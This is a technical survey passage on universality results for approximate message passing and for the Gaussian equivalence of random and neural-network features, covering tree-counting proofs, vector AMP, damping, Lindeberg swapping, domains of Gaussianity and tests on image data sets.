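Bayati and Montanari's theorem requires a matrix X with independent Gaussian entries, which no real data set has. Donoho and colleagues saw almost the same recovery boundary when they replaced the Gaussian entries with random signs or with rows of a Fourier matrix. Later theorems explain much of what they saw. If the entries are independent, state evolution usually holds unchanged. If they depend on one another, as in a Fourier matrix, a similar recursion often holds, but it involves the singular values of X, and AMP needs a different correction. These theorems describe the iterates at each step and do not settle whether the error of a fully trained model also stays the same.

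### Independent entries and the counting of trees

The conditioning proof does not extend to non-Gaussian matrices, because it needs the rest of the matrix to be independent of what earlier steps revealed. Non-Gaussian entries generally lack this property. For instance, if two random signs have a nonzero sum, their difference must be zero. *Universality of approximate message passing under a fourth-moment tail condition* (Dwivedi and Kim, 2026) proves that among independent entries with mean zero and equal variance, only Gaussian ones have the property in every direction.

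Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari found a proof that counts terms instead. It starts from polynomial denoisers, for which every iterate is a polynomial in the entries of W. A small example, adapted from Kogan (2025), in *Universality of AMP via Tree Pairings*, shows the method. Take the symmetric iteration without a signal, start from the vector of ones, and use the denoiser η(u) = u³. Then

u¹ⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ and u²ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(u¹ⱼ)³ − b₁, with b₁ ≈ 3.

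Expanding the cube gives a sum of products WᵢⱼWⱼₖWⱼₗWⱼₘ, each corresponding to a tree with root i, one child j and three leaves k, l and m. If a leaf has the same label as the root, the tree returns to i along the edge between i and j. The Onsager term removes the contribution of these trees, which is about 3 here.

The mean square of u²ᵢ is a sum over pairs of trees with eight edges in total. Because the entries have mean zero, any term in which some edge appears only once averages to zero. In the surviving terms, the two children coincide and the six leaf edges match up in pairs, which can happen in 15 ways. Each way leaves four labels free, giving about d⁴ terms that each average d⁻⁴. The total is 15, which matches the state evolution prediction, the average of Z⁶ for a standard Gaussian Z.

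Apart from the variance, the distribution of the entries matters only when an edge appears more than twice. If four leaf edges coincide, one fewer label is free than when they coincide in pairs, and the contribution is of order d·E[Wᵢⱼ⁴]. This is about 1/d for random signs, and in the limit only the variance matters.

Kogan applies the count to polynomials of degree D and to a number of steps that grows like log d/(D log D), and constructs counterexamples just beyond that range. The constants are too large for practical use. For a cubic denoiser and a million unknowns, the theorem guarantees less than one step.

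### Heavy tails and uneven variances

The count suggests that the higher moments only need to satisfy d·E|Wᵢⱼ|ᵖ → 0 for every p ≥ 3. Wang, Zhong and Fan (2024), in *Universality of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms and Tensor Networks*, proved state evolution under this condition. Earlier theorems by Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari and by Chen and Lam assumed tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

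Their proof has two parts. In the first, they write averages over the iterates, such as the mean squared error, as combinations of sums over labelled trees, which they call tensor networks. If every such network has the same limit for W as for a Gaussian matrix, AMP follows the same state evolution on both. This also holds for Lipschitz denoisers, which they approximate by polynomials. The first part assumes little about W beyond a bounded largest singular value. In the second, they evaluate the networks for a particular class of matrices, so extending the theorem to a new class requires redoing only that part.

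The condition holds for the connection matrix of a random network in which each node has only about log d neighbours. After standardisation, most entries are nearly zero and a few are about 1/√(log d), so d·E[Wᵢⱼ⁴] is about 1/log d. This tends to zero as d grows but is still 0.07 for a million nodes, so finite networks may deviate noticeably from the prediction.

For entries drawn from one fixed distribution, Dwivedi and Kim need only a finite fourth moment, which is enough to make the largest entry of X vanish as the problem grows. They cut off the extreme values, then replace the entries with Gaussian ones and bound the total change. Their condition excludes the sparse networks above but allows distributions with infinite fifth moments, which Wang and colleagues exclude. But their theorem requires continuously differentiable denoisers, so it does not cover soft thresholding.

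Wang and colleagues also allow the variance to differ from entry to entry, provided that every row and column has the same average variance in the limit and the pattern is unrelated to the signal and the starting vector. Dwivedi and Kim show that having the right average variance over the whole matrix is not enough. For example, if half the rows have variance 1.5/d and the other half 0.5/d, the coordinates of u¹ follow a mixture of two Gaussians instead of a single Gaussian.

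The remedy is to give every coordinate its own variance and its own Onsager coefficient. Hachem (2026), in *The SK model with a sparse variance profile*, proved that this works for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model with an arbitrary pattern of variances when the interactions are weak enough, even if each spin interacts with only about log d others. If all rows have the same total variance, all d coordinates again have the same variance.

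### When the recursion depends on the spectrum

Independence between entries is a strong assumption. *Rotationally invariant* matrices replace it with a different one. In the symmetric case, the eigenvectors of W form a uniformly random orthogonal matrix, while its eigenvalues are arbitrary and its entries can depend on one another.

Suppose half the eigenvalues of W are 1 and half are −1, so that W² is the identity. The entries have variance 1/d, as in the Gaussian case, and u¹ = Wŵ⁰ is again Gaussian. The cubic estimate ŵ¹ is the sum of its linear part, 3u¹, and a remainder v with mean square 15 − 9 = 6. Multiplying by W turns 3u¹ back into 3ŵ⁰, which the Onsager term removes completely. Only Wv remains, so u² has variance 6. With a Gaussian matrix the variance would be 15, because the linear part would also contribute fresh noise of variance 9.

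The correction itself fails two steps later. For any denoisers, the ordinary correction leaves a term −b₁b₂b₃ŵ⁰ in u⁴, a multiple of the starting vector. It comes from cycles of four distinct labels. For Gaussian matrices, the sum

κ₄ = (1/d) Σ WᵢⱼWⱼₖWₖₗWₗᵢ

over such cycles vanishes. Here W⁴ is the identity, so the same sum over all labels, distinct or not, equals 1. The terms with i = k contribute 1 and those with j = l contribute another 1, so the cycles with distinct labels must contribute −1.

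The limits of these cycle sums, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, are the *free cumulants* of the eigenvalue distribution. For a Gaussian matrix, κ₂ = 1 and all the others are zero. Wang and colleagues credit Fan with the algorithm that corrects for these cumulants and with its state evolution. To compute uᵗ⁺¹, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of every earlier estimate ŵˢ. If each denoiser uses only the latest iterate, the coefficient of ŵˢ is κₜ₋ₛ₊₁ times the product of the average derivatives of the denoisers applied since ŵˢ.

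*Universality of first-order methods on random and deterministic matrices* (Gorini, Jones and colleagues, 2026) interprets these coefficients in terms of trees. Wang and colleagues knew of no such interpretation in 2024. The coefficient for a coordinate is a sum over all closed walks that leave it, pass through distinct other coordinates and return. For Gaussian matrices, only walks to a neighbour and back contribute, which gives the ordinary Onsager term.

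### Vector AMP

Fan's algorithm has to store every earlier estimate. *Vector AMP* avoids this by passing on only the part of each estimate that does not depend linearly on its own input, like v in the example. For linear regression, Cademartori and Rush describe it as alternating between two estimators, each of which takes an input u, treated as the true weights plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/r. One is the usual denoiser η, which uses the distribution of the weights. The other uses the data:

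ŵ = (XᵀX/σ² + rI)⁻¹(Xᵀy/σ² + ru).

This is the posterior mean if the weights have a Gaussian prior centred on u with variance 1/r. Each estimator subtracts a multiple of its input from its output and rescales the result before passing it to the other estimator. For the denoiser η, with average derivative a, this gives (η(u) − au)/(1 − a). This function of u has average derivative zero, so no Onsager term is necessary.

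Vector AMP requires only that X have the same distribution after multiplication on the right by any orthogonal matrix, so its singular values can take almost any values. The algorithm needs a matrix inverse, but computing one singular value decomposition at the start reduces later steps to little more than two matrix multiplications. In experiments by Cademartori and Rush, vector AMP converged faster than GAMP on a range of matrices.

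For nonlinear labels, the existing theorems required a useful starting estimate independent of X, which a spectral estimate is not. Zhang, Ji and colleagues removed this requirement in *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models* (February 2026). They start from a spectral estimate and derive the weighting of the labels that achieves *weak recovery*, an overlap that stays above zero as d grows, with the fewest samples. This sample threshold equals the conjectured minimum for any efficient algorithm. They then prove state evolution for a generalised vector AMP that continues from this estimate, and show that its fixed points match the conjectured Bayes-optimal error.

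According to Zhang and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal error has been proved only for linear labels, and only when the singular values are not too spread out, so optimality in other cases still rests on conjecture. They also tested the theory on simulated diffraction measurements of a 32 × 32 photograph of a truck. The predictions remained accurate, although the measurement matrix was not rotationally invariant and the pixels were not independent.

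### Matrices with very little randomness

A uniformly random orthogonal matrix takes about d² random numbers to generate. Dudeja, Lu and Sen (2023), in *Universality of Approximate Message Passing with Semi-Random Matrices*, showed that d coin flips can be enough. Their *semi-random* matrices have the form SΨS, where Ψ is a fixed matrix and S is diagonal with independent random signs. The fixed matrix must satisfy four conditions:

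- no entry is much larger than 1/√d;
- the largest singular value stays bounded as d grows;
- the inner product of any two different rows is at most about 1/√d;
- all rows have nearly the same squared length.

Any symmetric orthogonal matrix without large entries qualifies. Their main example has entries

sᵢsⱼ · 2/√(2d+1) · sin(2πij/(2d+1)),

where the sᵢ are random signs. Without the signs, this is the discrete sine transform, which physicists had studied since the 1990s as a spin glass with no randomness at all. They conjectured that it behaves like a random orthogonal matrix.

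Dudeja and colleagues analyse only algorithms of the form uᵗ⁺¹ = M(η(uᵗ) − cₜuᵗ), where M is the semi-random matrix and cₜ removes the linear part of the denoiser's output. Wang and colleagues note that these algorithms depend on the eigenvalues only through their mean square, so matrices with different spectra can share one state evolution. They treat more general algorithms, which have Onsager terms for all earlier iterates and depend on the whole spectrum. Their matrices need a random permutation as well as random signs. These matrices include randomly chosen rows of Hadamard and Fourier matrices, so the results cover measurements like those in the 2009 experiments.

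Gorini and colleagues proved that, for polynomial denoisers and a fixed number of steps, any symmetric orthogonal matrix without large entries, even a deterministic one, behaves like a random one, provided the direction of the all-ones vector is first projected out of both. The claim is false without this projection. For example, multiplying a Hadamard matrix whose first row is constant by the all-ones vector gives one entry of size √d and zeros elsewhere. The average cube of these entries is √d, which diverges.

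They suggest that this alignment is why AMP often diverges on such matrices in practice, a problem that Schniter had reported. The explanation fits photographs well, because the constant row of a Hadamard matrix measures the sum of all pixels, which is usually far larger than any other measurement.

### Universality for non-separable denoisers

Universality can fail even when the entries of X are independent if the denoiser acts on the whole vector. *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* gives an example with n = d, no noise and all true weights equal to 1. The denoiser applies a Lipschitz function to each coordinate and then multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix whose first row and column are constant. The orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so the denoiser is Lipschitz and state evolution holds for Gaussian X.

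The first coordinate of the output is 1/√d times a sum of d terms, each with nonzero mean c, so it is about c√d. The prediction for example i therefore contains the term c√d·xᵢ₁. This term is Gaussian if the entries are Gaussian, but if they are random signs ±1/√d, it equals ±c and the residuals follow a mixture of two Gaussians instead of one.

The *Bounded Composition Property* excludes this. It treats each polynomial denoiser as an array of coefficients and considers products of any fixed number of these arrays, summed over their indices in any connected pattern where every index appears an even number of times. Each such sum must be at most a constant times d. For separable denoisers, this sum has d bounded terms, so the property holds. The example violates the bound because the first coordinate alone contributes d². For Lipschitz denoisers, universality holds if polynomials with this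 property approximate them well enough.

The paper verifies the condition for image filters with a small window, for functions of the singular values when the signal has generic singular vectors, and for separable functions placed between generic linear maps. In simulations with a smoothing filter on 150 × 150 images, matrices with random-sign entries and matrices with Gaussian entries gave nearly identical reconstructions, and the error followed state evolution in both cases.

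### Divergence and damping

Two ordinary features of real data, a nonzero mean and widely spread singular values, can make AMP diverge. A linear denoiser, which multiplies its input by a constant c, shows how. Along each singular direction of X, the errors in the estimate and the residual then follow a two-variable linear recursion. If x is the corresponding eigenvalue of XᵀX, solving the recursion shows that the error dies out when

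x < (1 + c)(1 + α/c)

and grows without bound when x is larger. A Gaussian matrix is always safe, because its largest eigenvalue, (1 + √α)², never exceeds the right-hand side.

The margin is small, though. In the worked example from the section on state evolution, α = 2 and c settles at 0.852, which gives a limit of 6.2. For Gaussian data, the largest eigenvalue is 5.83 and the average is 2. A principal component with 3.1 times the average variance is enough to break the algorithm, and many real data sets have components far stronger than that.

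A nonzero mean is worse because its effect grows with the size of the problem. If every entry has a mean of m standard deviations, the matrix gains a component whose squared singular value is m²n. With n = 2000 and d = 1000, a mean of 3.5 percent of the standard deviation makes the iteration diverge. At 10 percent, the largest eigenvalue is about 23, and the error along its eigenvector changes sign and grows about 8.5-fold at every step. In linear regression, subtracting the column means from X and the average label from y removes the problem.

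The general-purpose fix is *damping*, which moves the estimate and the residual only a fraction δ of the way from their old values to their new ones. In the linear example, a small enough δ always restores convergence. With the 10 percent mean and the same α, δ must be below 0.57 at d = 1000 and below 0.21 at d = 10,000. For a large eigenvalue x, the upper limit on δ is about 2√(α/(cx)).

The most visible drawback of damping is slower convergence. On a Gaussian matrix in this example, the squared distance to the fixed point shrinks by 14 percent per step with δ = 0.2, compared with 64 percent without damping, so each tenfold reduction takes about 15 steps instead of two or three. The simple form of state evolution also no longer applies, because each damped iterate mixes several earlier ones and the Onsager term was designed for an undamped update.

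Damping does not change an algorithm's fixed points, so if the Onsager coefficient is wrong for the spectrum of X, the algorithm may still converge to a worse estimate than the data allow. Zhang and colleagues compared methods for phase retrieval on two matrices from the GTEx project, which measures gene activity in human tissues. GAMP started to work at the same sample ratio as their vector AMP but reached a lower overlap with the true signal. Vector AMP performed best and stayed close to the prediction for rotationally invariant matrices.

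## Replacing neural network features with Gaussian ones

The last layer of a neural network is a linear model whose inputs are nonlinear functions of the data, computed by the layers below. These inputs are not Gaussian, and they depend on one another in ways that the theorems on independent or randomly rotated entries do not cover. The simplest network with this difficulty is the *random features model*, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and training adjusts only the last layer. Rahimi and Recht introduced it in 2007 as a substitute for kernel methods that needs less computation.

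The first layer computes p features aⱼ = f(⟨cⱼ, x⟩), where x is the input, f is an activation function and cⱼ is the j-th row of a p × d matrix C with independent standard Gaussian entries. The network predicts from ⟨a, θ⟩, where θ holds the p trained weights and has norm of order one, so a typical weight is about 1/√p. The label depends on z = ⟨x, w⋆⟩ as before, and n, p and d grow in proportion.

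### A constant, a linear part and noise

For a random input, each projection uⱼ = ⟨cⱼ, x⟩ is close to a standard Gaussian. Any activation then splits into three uncorrelated parts, f(u) = κ₀ + κ₁u + remainder, with

- κ₀ = E[f(Z)];
- κ₁ = E[Z f(Z)];
- κ⋆² = E[f(Z)²] − κ₀² − κ₁², the variance of the remainder,

where Z is a standard Gaussian. *Gaussian equivalence* is the statement that training and test errors stay the same in the limit if we replace each feature with

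gⱼ = κ₀ + κ₁⟨cⱼ, x⟩ + κ⋆ξⱼ,

where the ξⱼ are fresh, independent standard Gaussians.

For the ReLU function f(u) = max(0, u), the mean is κ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Both E[Z f(Z)] and E[f(Z)²] equal E[Z²; Z > 0], which is 0.5 because E[Z²] = 1 and half of it comes from Z > 0. So κ₁ = 0.5 and κ⋆² = E[f(Z)²] − κ₀² − κ₁² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091, which gives κ⋆ ≈ 0.301.

| Activation | κ₀ | κ₁ | κ⋆ | Share of the variance that is linear |
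|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.301 | 73% |
| tanh | 0 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 93% |
| sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0.603 | 64% |

### Why the remainder acts like noise

Independent noise can stand in for the remainder, even though the remainder is a fixed function of x, partly because the remainders of different features are almost uncorrelated. The projections uᵢ and uⱼ have correlation rᵢⱼ = ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩/d, which is of order 1/√d. If we expand f in Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials of the Gaussian distribution, the covariance of two remainders is h₂²rᵢⱼ² + h₃²rᵢⱼ³ + …, where h₂ and h₃ are the coefficients of the quadratic and cubic terms. This covariance is only of order 1/d. The average of these covariances adds up along a single direction, the all-ones vector, and the matrix of their fluctuations around that average has vanishing operator norm. Apart from that direction, the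 covariance matrix of the features is close to κ₁²CCᵀ/d + κ⋆²I, which is the covariance of the Gaussian features.

Counting coefficients gives a more intuitive reason. For ReLU, h₂² = 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080, so the quadratic term accounts for 88 percent of the remainder's variance. A general quadratic function of x has about d²/2 coefficients, too many to determine from a number of labels proportional to d. This argument no longer applies once n and p are of order d².

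The equivalence therefore limits what the network can learn. On a new input, ⟨a, θ⟩ and z are jointly Gaussian, so the prediction, apart from its constant part, is uncorrelated with z² − 1. If the label is z² − 1, the model cannot do better than predicting zero, however much data it has in the proportional limit. Cui (2024), in *Topics in statistical physics of high-dimensional machine learning*, describes Gaussian universality as a limit on what such networks can express.

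The noise causes error even when the target is linear. If the label is z itself, the best θ leaves a fraction of the variance of z unexplained, however large n/d is. This fraction is the average of κ⋆²/(κ⋆² + κ₁²λ) over the eigenvalues λ of CᵀC/d. For ReLU features it is 45 percent when p = d, 23 percent when p = 2d and 4 percent when p = 10d, because the noise averages out over more features.

In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of effective noise to calculate how well a classifier's confidence matches the true class probabilities. They found that this match, like the test error, can follow a double-descent curve as p grows, even with the best ridge penalty.

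### From fixed weights to trained weights

For a weight vector chosen without looking at the data, the equivalence is a central limit theorem. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) proved a version that does not require a random first layer. Some rows of C may be strongly correlated, as happens after training, as long as the sum of the fourth powers of all pairwise correlations is much smaller than √p. The bound also depends on h₂, which is zero for odd activations such as tanh but not for ReLU. With ReLU and a random first layer, the bound is small only when θ is nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector.

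Trained weights depend on the training data, so the central limit theorem does not apply to them directly. Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence survives training. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved it for the random features model under the following conditions:

- the inputs and the first layer are Gaussian and independent of each other;
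- the loss is convex and three times differentiable, with derivatives that do not grow too fast;
- the penalty is strongly convex, as the ridge penalty is;
- the activation is odd and has three bounded derivatives.

Under these conditions, the minimum of the training objective has the same limit for the real and the Gaussian features. The test errors also agree if the Gaussian problem has a limit that varies smoothly under small additions to the objective. The requirement that f be odd excludes ReLU, but Hu and Lu regard this as a limitation of the proof. In their simulations of ridge regression with ReLU features, the real and Gaussian models already had nearly the same errors at d = 200 and n = 600. Logistic regression with tanh features gave the same result.

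### Swapping one row at a time

The proof uses a method that Lindeberg devised a century ago for the central limit theorem. It moves from one of the two training problems to the other in n small steps.

1. Let Φₖ be the minimum of the training objective, summed over examples, when the first k rows of the feature matrix are Gaussian and the others are real. Then Φ₀ belongs to the real problem and Φₙ to the Gaussian one.
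2. The problems behind Φₖ₋₁ and Φₖ differ only in row k. Deleting that row from both leaves the same problem, whose minimiser does not depend on either version of the row.
3. Putting a row back raises the minimum by approximately the smallest value of ℓ(y, t) + (t − ω)²/(2v) over t. As in the leave-one-out argument for trained models, ω is the prediction without the row and v is the response.
4. Since ω is the projection of a row onto weights independent of it, the central limit theorem does apply. The pair (ω, z) has nearly the same distribution for the real and the Gaussian row, and v converges to a common value. The expected increases therefore differ by only about 1/√p, up to powers of log p.
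5. The n swaps change the objective by a total of about √p, which is a change of about 1/√p per example.

Step 3 uses strong convexity to guarantee that one row moves the minimiser only slightly. Step 4 also needs every trained weight to be not much larger than the typical 1/√p, because the central limit theorem would fail if a single feature dominated. Hu and Lu prove this bound as well.

The proof gets from the training objective to the test error by adding two small terms to the objective, one proportional to the variance of the prediction and the other to its covariance with z. The derivatives of the minimum with respect to the two coefficients, taken at zero, are the variance and covariance at the trained weights. The minimum is the same in both models, so these derivatives are also the same, and together they determine the test error.

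### The domain of Gaussianity

The Lindeberg argument fails for a non-convex loss because changing one row can move the minimiser far away. In *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Saeed and Montanari (2022, revised June 2026) bound the change in the minimum value without tracking the minimiser. Their condition concerns the directions in which training may search for weights.

For a feature vector a, a *domain of Gaussianity* is a sequence of symmetric convex sets Sₚ of weight vectors such that, for every bounded Lipschitz function ψ,

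sup over θ in Sₚ of |E ψ(⟨θ, a⟩) − E ψ(⟨θ, g⟩)| → 0,

where g is a Gaussian vector with a suitable mean and covariance. The supremum means that the approximation must hold for the worst direction in the set. If the features are independent with unit variance, the vectors of bounded length whose largest entry is at most some εₚ → 0 form such a domain. For random features, a largest entry below a constant times p^(−δ), for some fixed δ > 0, is enough.

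The theorem covers a loss that depends on a fixed number of projections of the features, so the model can be a small network applied to the features. The loss must be Lipschitz or grow polynomially, but it need not be convex. Every projection must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and n/p must stay bounded above and below. If the allowed weights and the teacher's weights all lie in a domain of Gaussianity, the minimum training error has the same limit for real and Gaussian features. For random features, the activation no longer has to be odd, but it must have mean zero under a Gaussian input and three bounded derivatives.

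### Two cases where the minimum changes

Saeed and Montanari begin with two examples in which the mean and covariance match and the minimum training error does not.

In the first, each data vector a has a single nonzero entry, equal to +√p or −√p, in a random position. The entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, so the Gaussian match is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. The weights θ must all be ±1/√p, and the loss is |⟨θ, a⟩|. Every allowed θ then gives ⟨θ, a⟩ = ±1 for every example, so the average loss is exactly 1. For Gaussian data, any fixed θ has an average loss of E|Z| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and optimising over θ can only lower it.

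In the second example, the entries are independent random signs, and θ may be any vector of length one. The loss is |1 − |t|| when the prediction t lies between −2 and 2, and 1 outside that range. Putting all the weight on one coordinate makes every prediction ±1, so the training error is zero. On Gaussian data, any fixed θ has an average loss of about 0.52, and when n/p is large enough, no choice of θ brings the training error near zero.

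The second example shows that independent entries alone are not enough, even though the largest-entry domain above covers most directions. In both examples, only weights with non-Gaussian projections attain the minimum for the real data. According to the theorem, this is essentially the only way the equivalence of training errors can fail.

### Fitted values are not Gaussian

Saeed and Montanari point out that the theorem does not follow just from the trained weights lying in the domain of Gaussianity. The domain guarantees a Gaussian projection for a weight vector that does not depend on the example, but the trained weights depend on every training example. The guarantee therefore does not show that the predictions on the training examples are Gaussian, or that the average loss must match.

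The fitted values generally have a non-Gaussian distribution even when the features are exactly Gaussian. For a convex loss with a ridge penalty, they are distributed as prox(ω). With the absolute loss |y − t|, for example, prox moves ω towards the label by at most v and stops if it reaches the label. A positive fraction of the training examples then have a residual of exactly zero, which a Gaussian distribution cannot produce.

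Hu and Lu saw the same effect in histograms of fitted values for logistic regression on tanh features, with d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1800. The histograms departed further from a Gaussian curve as the ridge penalty weakened. Under the equivalence, both models share this non-Gaussian distribution, or at least the average loss that comes from it.

### A continuous path between the two data sets

Saeed and Montanari replace the row-by-row swap with a rotation that changes all rows at once. For features with mean zero, row i at time t is

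uᵢ(t) = sin(t)·aᵢ + cos(t)·gᵢ,

which moves from the Gaussian row at t = 0 to the real one at t = π/2. Its velocity is cos(t)·aᵢ − sin(t)·gᵢ. If aᵢ were Gaussian with the same covariance as gᵢ, the position and the velocity would be uncorrelated Gaussians and therefore independent. The velocity has mean zero, so the expected change in any smooth function of the data would be zero at every moment. The proof has to show that real features behave almost the same way.

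The minimum is not a smooth function of the data, so they first replace it with

−(1/(nβ)) log Σ exp(−nβ R(θ)),

where R(θ) is the training objective and the sum runs over a fine grid of allowed weights. This differs from the minimum over the grid by at most a constant divided by β, and it has a derivative even if the minimiser jumps.

For each row, the derivative contains a ratio of two averages over θ, both weighted without using that row. The denominator is hard to handle because it depends on the row through all the weight vectors on the grid. The proof approximates its reciprocal by a polynomial whose degree does not grow with n. A power of an average over θ is an average over several independent copies of θ, so the row now enters only through a fixed number of projections. These projections are jointly Gaussian in the limit because each copy lies in the domain of Gaussianity, and the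 Gaussian calculation then gives zero.

### What carries over to the test error

Equal training errors do not imply equal test errors when the loss is non-convex, because several weight vectors can fit the data equally well and predict differently. Saeed and Montanari therefore need more conditions for the test error, all of which can be checked on the Gaussian model alone. For example, it is enough that the loss is convex, the penalty is strongly convex, and the training and test errors of the Gaussian model converge. For non-convex losses, it is enough that, in the Gaussian model, every weight vector with a test error away from the limit has a training error clearly above the minimum.

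If the model has enough parameters to fit noisy labels perfectly, the second condition usually fails. For this case, they prove instead that the lowest test error among all weight vectors that fit the data almost perfectly is the same for real and Gaussian features, provided that in the Gaussian model this error changes continuously with the allowed training error. The same holds for the highest test error. These results don't determine which of the perfect fits an algorithm such as gradient descent finds.

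Restricting the weights to a domain of Gaussianity is artificial, since training does not normally impose it, but the restriction sometimes holds automatically. With no penalty and at least (1 + δ)n features, for a fixed δ > 0, infinitely many weight vectors give the same predictions on the training data. Saeed and Montanari show that if some minimiser has bounded length, there is also one without large entries. This applies, for example, to a network with two hidden layers in which only the weights between them are trained, using the logistic loss.

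They also simulated a non-convex problem with n = 200, in which the model applies tanh to ⟨a, θ⟩ and the loss is the squared error. Training and test errors for tanh random features stayed close to those for the matching Gaussian features as p varied. The minimiser's largest entry behaved as the theorem requires, although they had not constrained it.

### Other features and classifiers

*Neural tangent features* describe a network whose weights barely move during training. A two-layer network with m hidden units is then approximately linear in the change of its first-layer weights, and its features are the p = md numbers f′(⟨cⱼ, x⟩)xₗ, one for each hidden unit j and input coordinate l. Saeed and Montanari proved the Gaussian equivalence for these features with m proportional to d and n proportional to d². Each feature vector depends on only d numbers, so the vectors lie on a curved surface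 of dimension at most d in p-dimensional space, while the matching Gaussian vectors spread over the whole space.

The domain of Gaussianity is also different here, because the largest singular value of θ, arranged as a d × m matrix, must be at most of order 1/√d. Putting all the weight on one hidden unit, spread evenly over its input coordinates, violates this bound even though every entry is small. The prediction is then the product of a Gaussian variable and a function of another Gaussian variable, and this product is not Gaussian.

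The proof assumes that E[f′(Z)] and E[Z f′(Z)] are both zero, which rules out ReLU and tanh. The simulations used tanh and still matched the theory, so the result probably holds without this assumption.

A *max-margin classifier* picks the separating plane farthest from its nearest training example. Its objective depends on that nearest example, not on an average over examples, so the theorem for training error does not apply as stated. Researchers had analysed the classifier for random features by assuming Gaussian equivalence. Saeed and Montanari report that they later proved universality for it with Ruan and Sohn.

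For networks with several frozen random layers, the three coefficients can be applied layer by layer. A sign feature always has variance 1, and a fraction 2/π of that variance is linear in the layer below. After three layers, only (2/π)³ ≈ 26 percent of a feature's variance is linear in x, and the rest acts like noise, some of it correlated between features. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) proves that the Gaussian replacement gives the same test error for ridge regression when the teacher and the student share the same frozen layers. It conjectures the same for other convex losses and for different architectures, and supports this with simulations. Cui's thesis, which includes this work, treats the noise that depth adds as implicit regularisation.

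### Tests on images

The theorems, at least those for neural network features, assume Gaussian inputs, but photographs are not Gaussian. As an intermediate step, Goldt and colleagues used images from generative networks, which turn a Gaussian vector into a picture. A teacher network computed the labels from that vector, so the theory depended only on the covariances of the pixels with one another and with the vector. For a student with two hidden units trained on each image once, the predicted test error closely matched the test error in a single training run. This held for generators with random weights, including a five-layer one mapping 100 numbers to 3072 pixel values, and for generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

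Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, then turned to real images. They proved formulas for a model in which the teacher's and the student's features are jointly Gaussian with arbitrary covariances, and conjectured that the formulas also hold for many real features. The formulas generalise the three-number equations for trained models by averaging over the eigenvalues of the feature covariance.

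To apply them to a data set one needs a teacher, which real data do not supply. For ridge regression, Loureiro and colleagues showed that the choice does not matter. Every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels gives the same prediction, because the formulas use only the mean squared label and the average product of label and features. They estimated these quantities and the covariance from the full 70,000 images of each data set, then compared the theory with ridge regression on smaller samples, averaged over 10 runs:

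- **MNIST.** The task was to separate odd from even handwritten digits. The theory matched the measured errors for raw pixels, for 1953 random features and for a fixed wavelet-based transform with the same number of outputs. It also located the peak of the double-descent curve.
- **Fashion-MNIST.** The task was to separate clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. The features came from a network with 2352 hidden units, taken at several stages of its training. The match was again close, although after 200 passes over the data the features spanned only 380 dimensions.

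The agreement weakens as the sample approaches the full data set. A student trained on enough examples recovers a linear teacher exactly, so the theory predicts zero test error, but the real error levels off above zero.

Ridge regression is a favourable test, however, because its errors depend on the data only through sample and population covariances, whose spectra are the same for a wide class of distributions. Loureiro and colleagues found that the theory failed when they measured the fraction of misclassified Fashion-MNIST images instead of the squared error.

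The Gaussian theory failed again for logistic regression on real grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, where the task was to tell animals from other objects. It was accurate on images from a generative network trained to imitate CIFAR-10, with labels from a teacher network. With 2048 training images and 1024 features, the distribution of predictions for the real images differed from the theoretical one mainly in its tails. Many different teachers reproduce the class labels exactly, and Loureiro and colleagues left open whether a better choice among them would make the prediction accurate.

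## When the Gaussian replacement gives wrong answers

On real images, the Gaussian theory worked for some losses and failed for others. Part of the difficulty in explaining this is that "universality" has at least three meanings, which Yaakoubi and colleagues separate:

- *Performance universality*: the errors stay the same when Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance replace the real data.
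- *Score universality*: the trained model's prediction ⟨x, ŵ⟩ on a new input has a Gaussian distribution in the limit.
- *Minimiser universality*: the trained weights ŵ vary from one data set to the next like a Gaussian vector.

Hu and Lu, and separately Saeed and Montanari, derive performance universality from a strong form of score universality. The errors on the original data and its Gaussian replacement can also agree when the predictions are far from Gaussian, but whether they do depends on the loss.

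### Why squared loss is a special case

Yaakoubi and colleagues fitted a linear teacher with d = 30 and n = 50, using inputs whose entries are independent and have a two-peaked distribution. The training loss was (1−c)(t−y)² + c|t−y|, where t is the prediction, which is the squared loss at c = 0 and the absolute loss at c = 1. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave the right test error at c = 0, although the histogram of predictions was visibly non-Gaussian, but gave the wrong error for c > 0. For two-peaked entries to cause this failure, the weights must also lie outside the domain of Gaussianity, by relying heavily on a few coordinates.

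In the fixed-point equations for a trained model, the data enter through averages of the output function. For squared loss this function is linear in the prediction, so the averages involve only means, variances and covariances, which the Gaussian copy shares. For other losses, the averages depend on the whole distribution. The test loss matters for the same reason. Suppose the prediction error is ±1 with equal probability plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/4. Its mean square is 1.25 and its mean absolute value is 1.01, while a Gaussian error with the same mean square has a mean absolute value of 0.89.

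For the predictions themselves, Yaakoubi and colleagues give the approximation

⟨x, ŵ⟩ ≈ ⟨x, w̄⟩ + τZ,

where w̄ is the average of ŵ over data sets, Z is an independent standard Gaussian and τ measures how much ŵ varies between data sets. The random variation in ŵ is unrelated to the new input and adds up to Gaussian noise, but the projection on w̄ keeps whatever shape the data give it. The prediction is therefore Gaussian exactly when ⟨x, w̄⟩ is.

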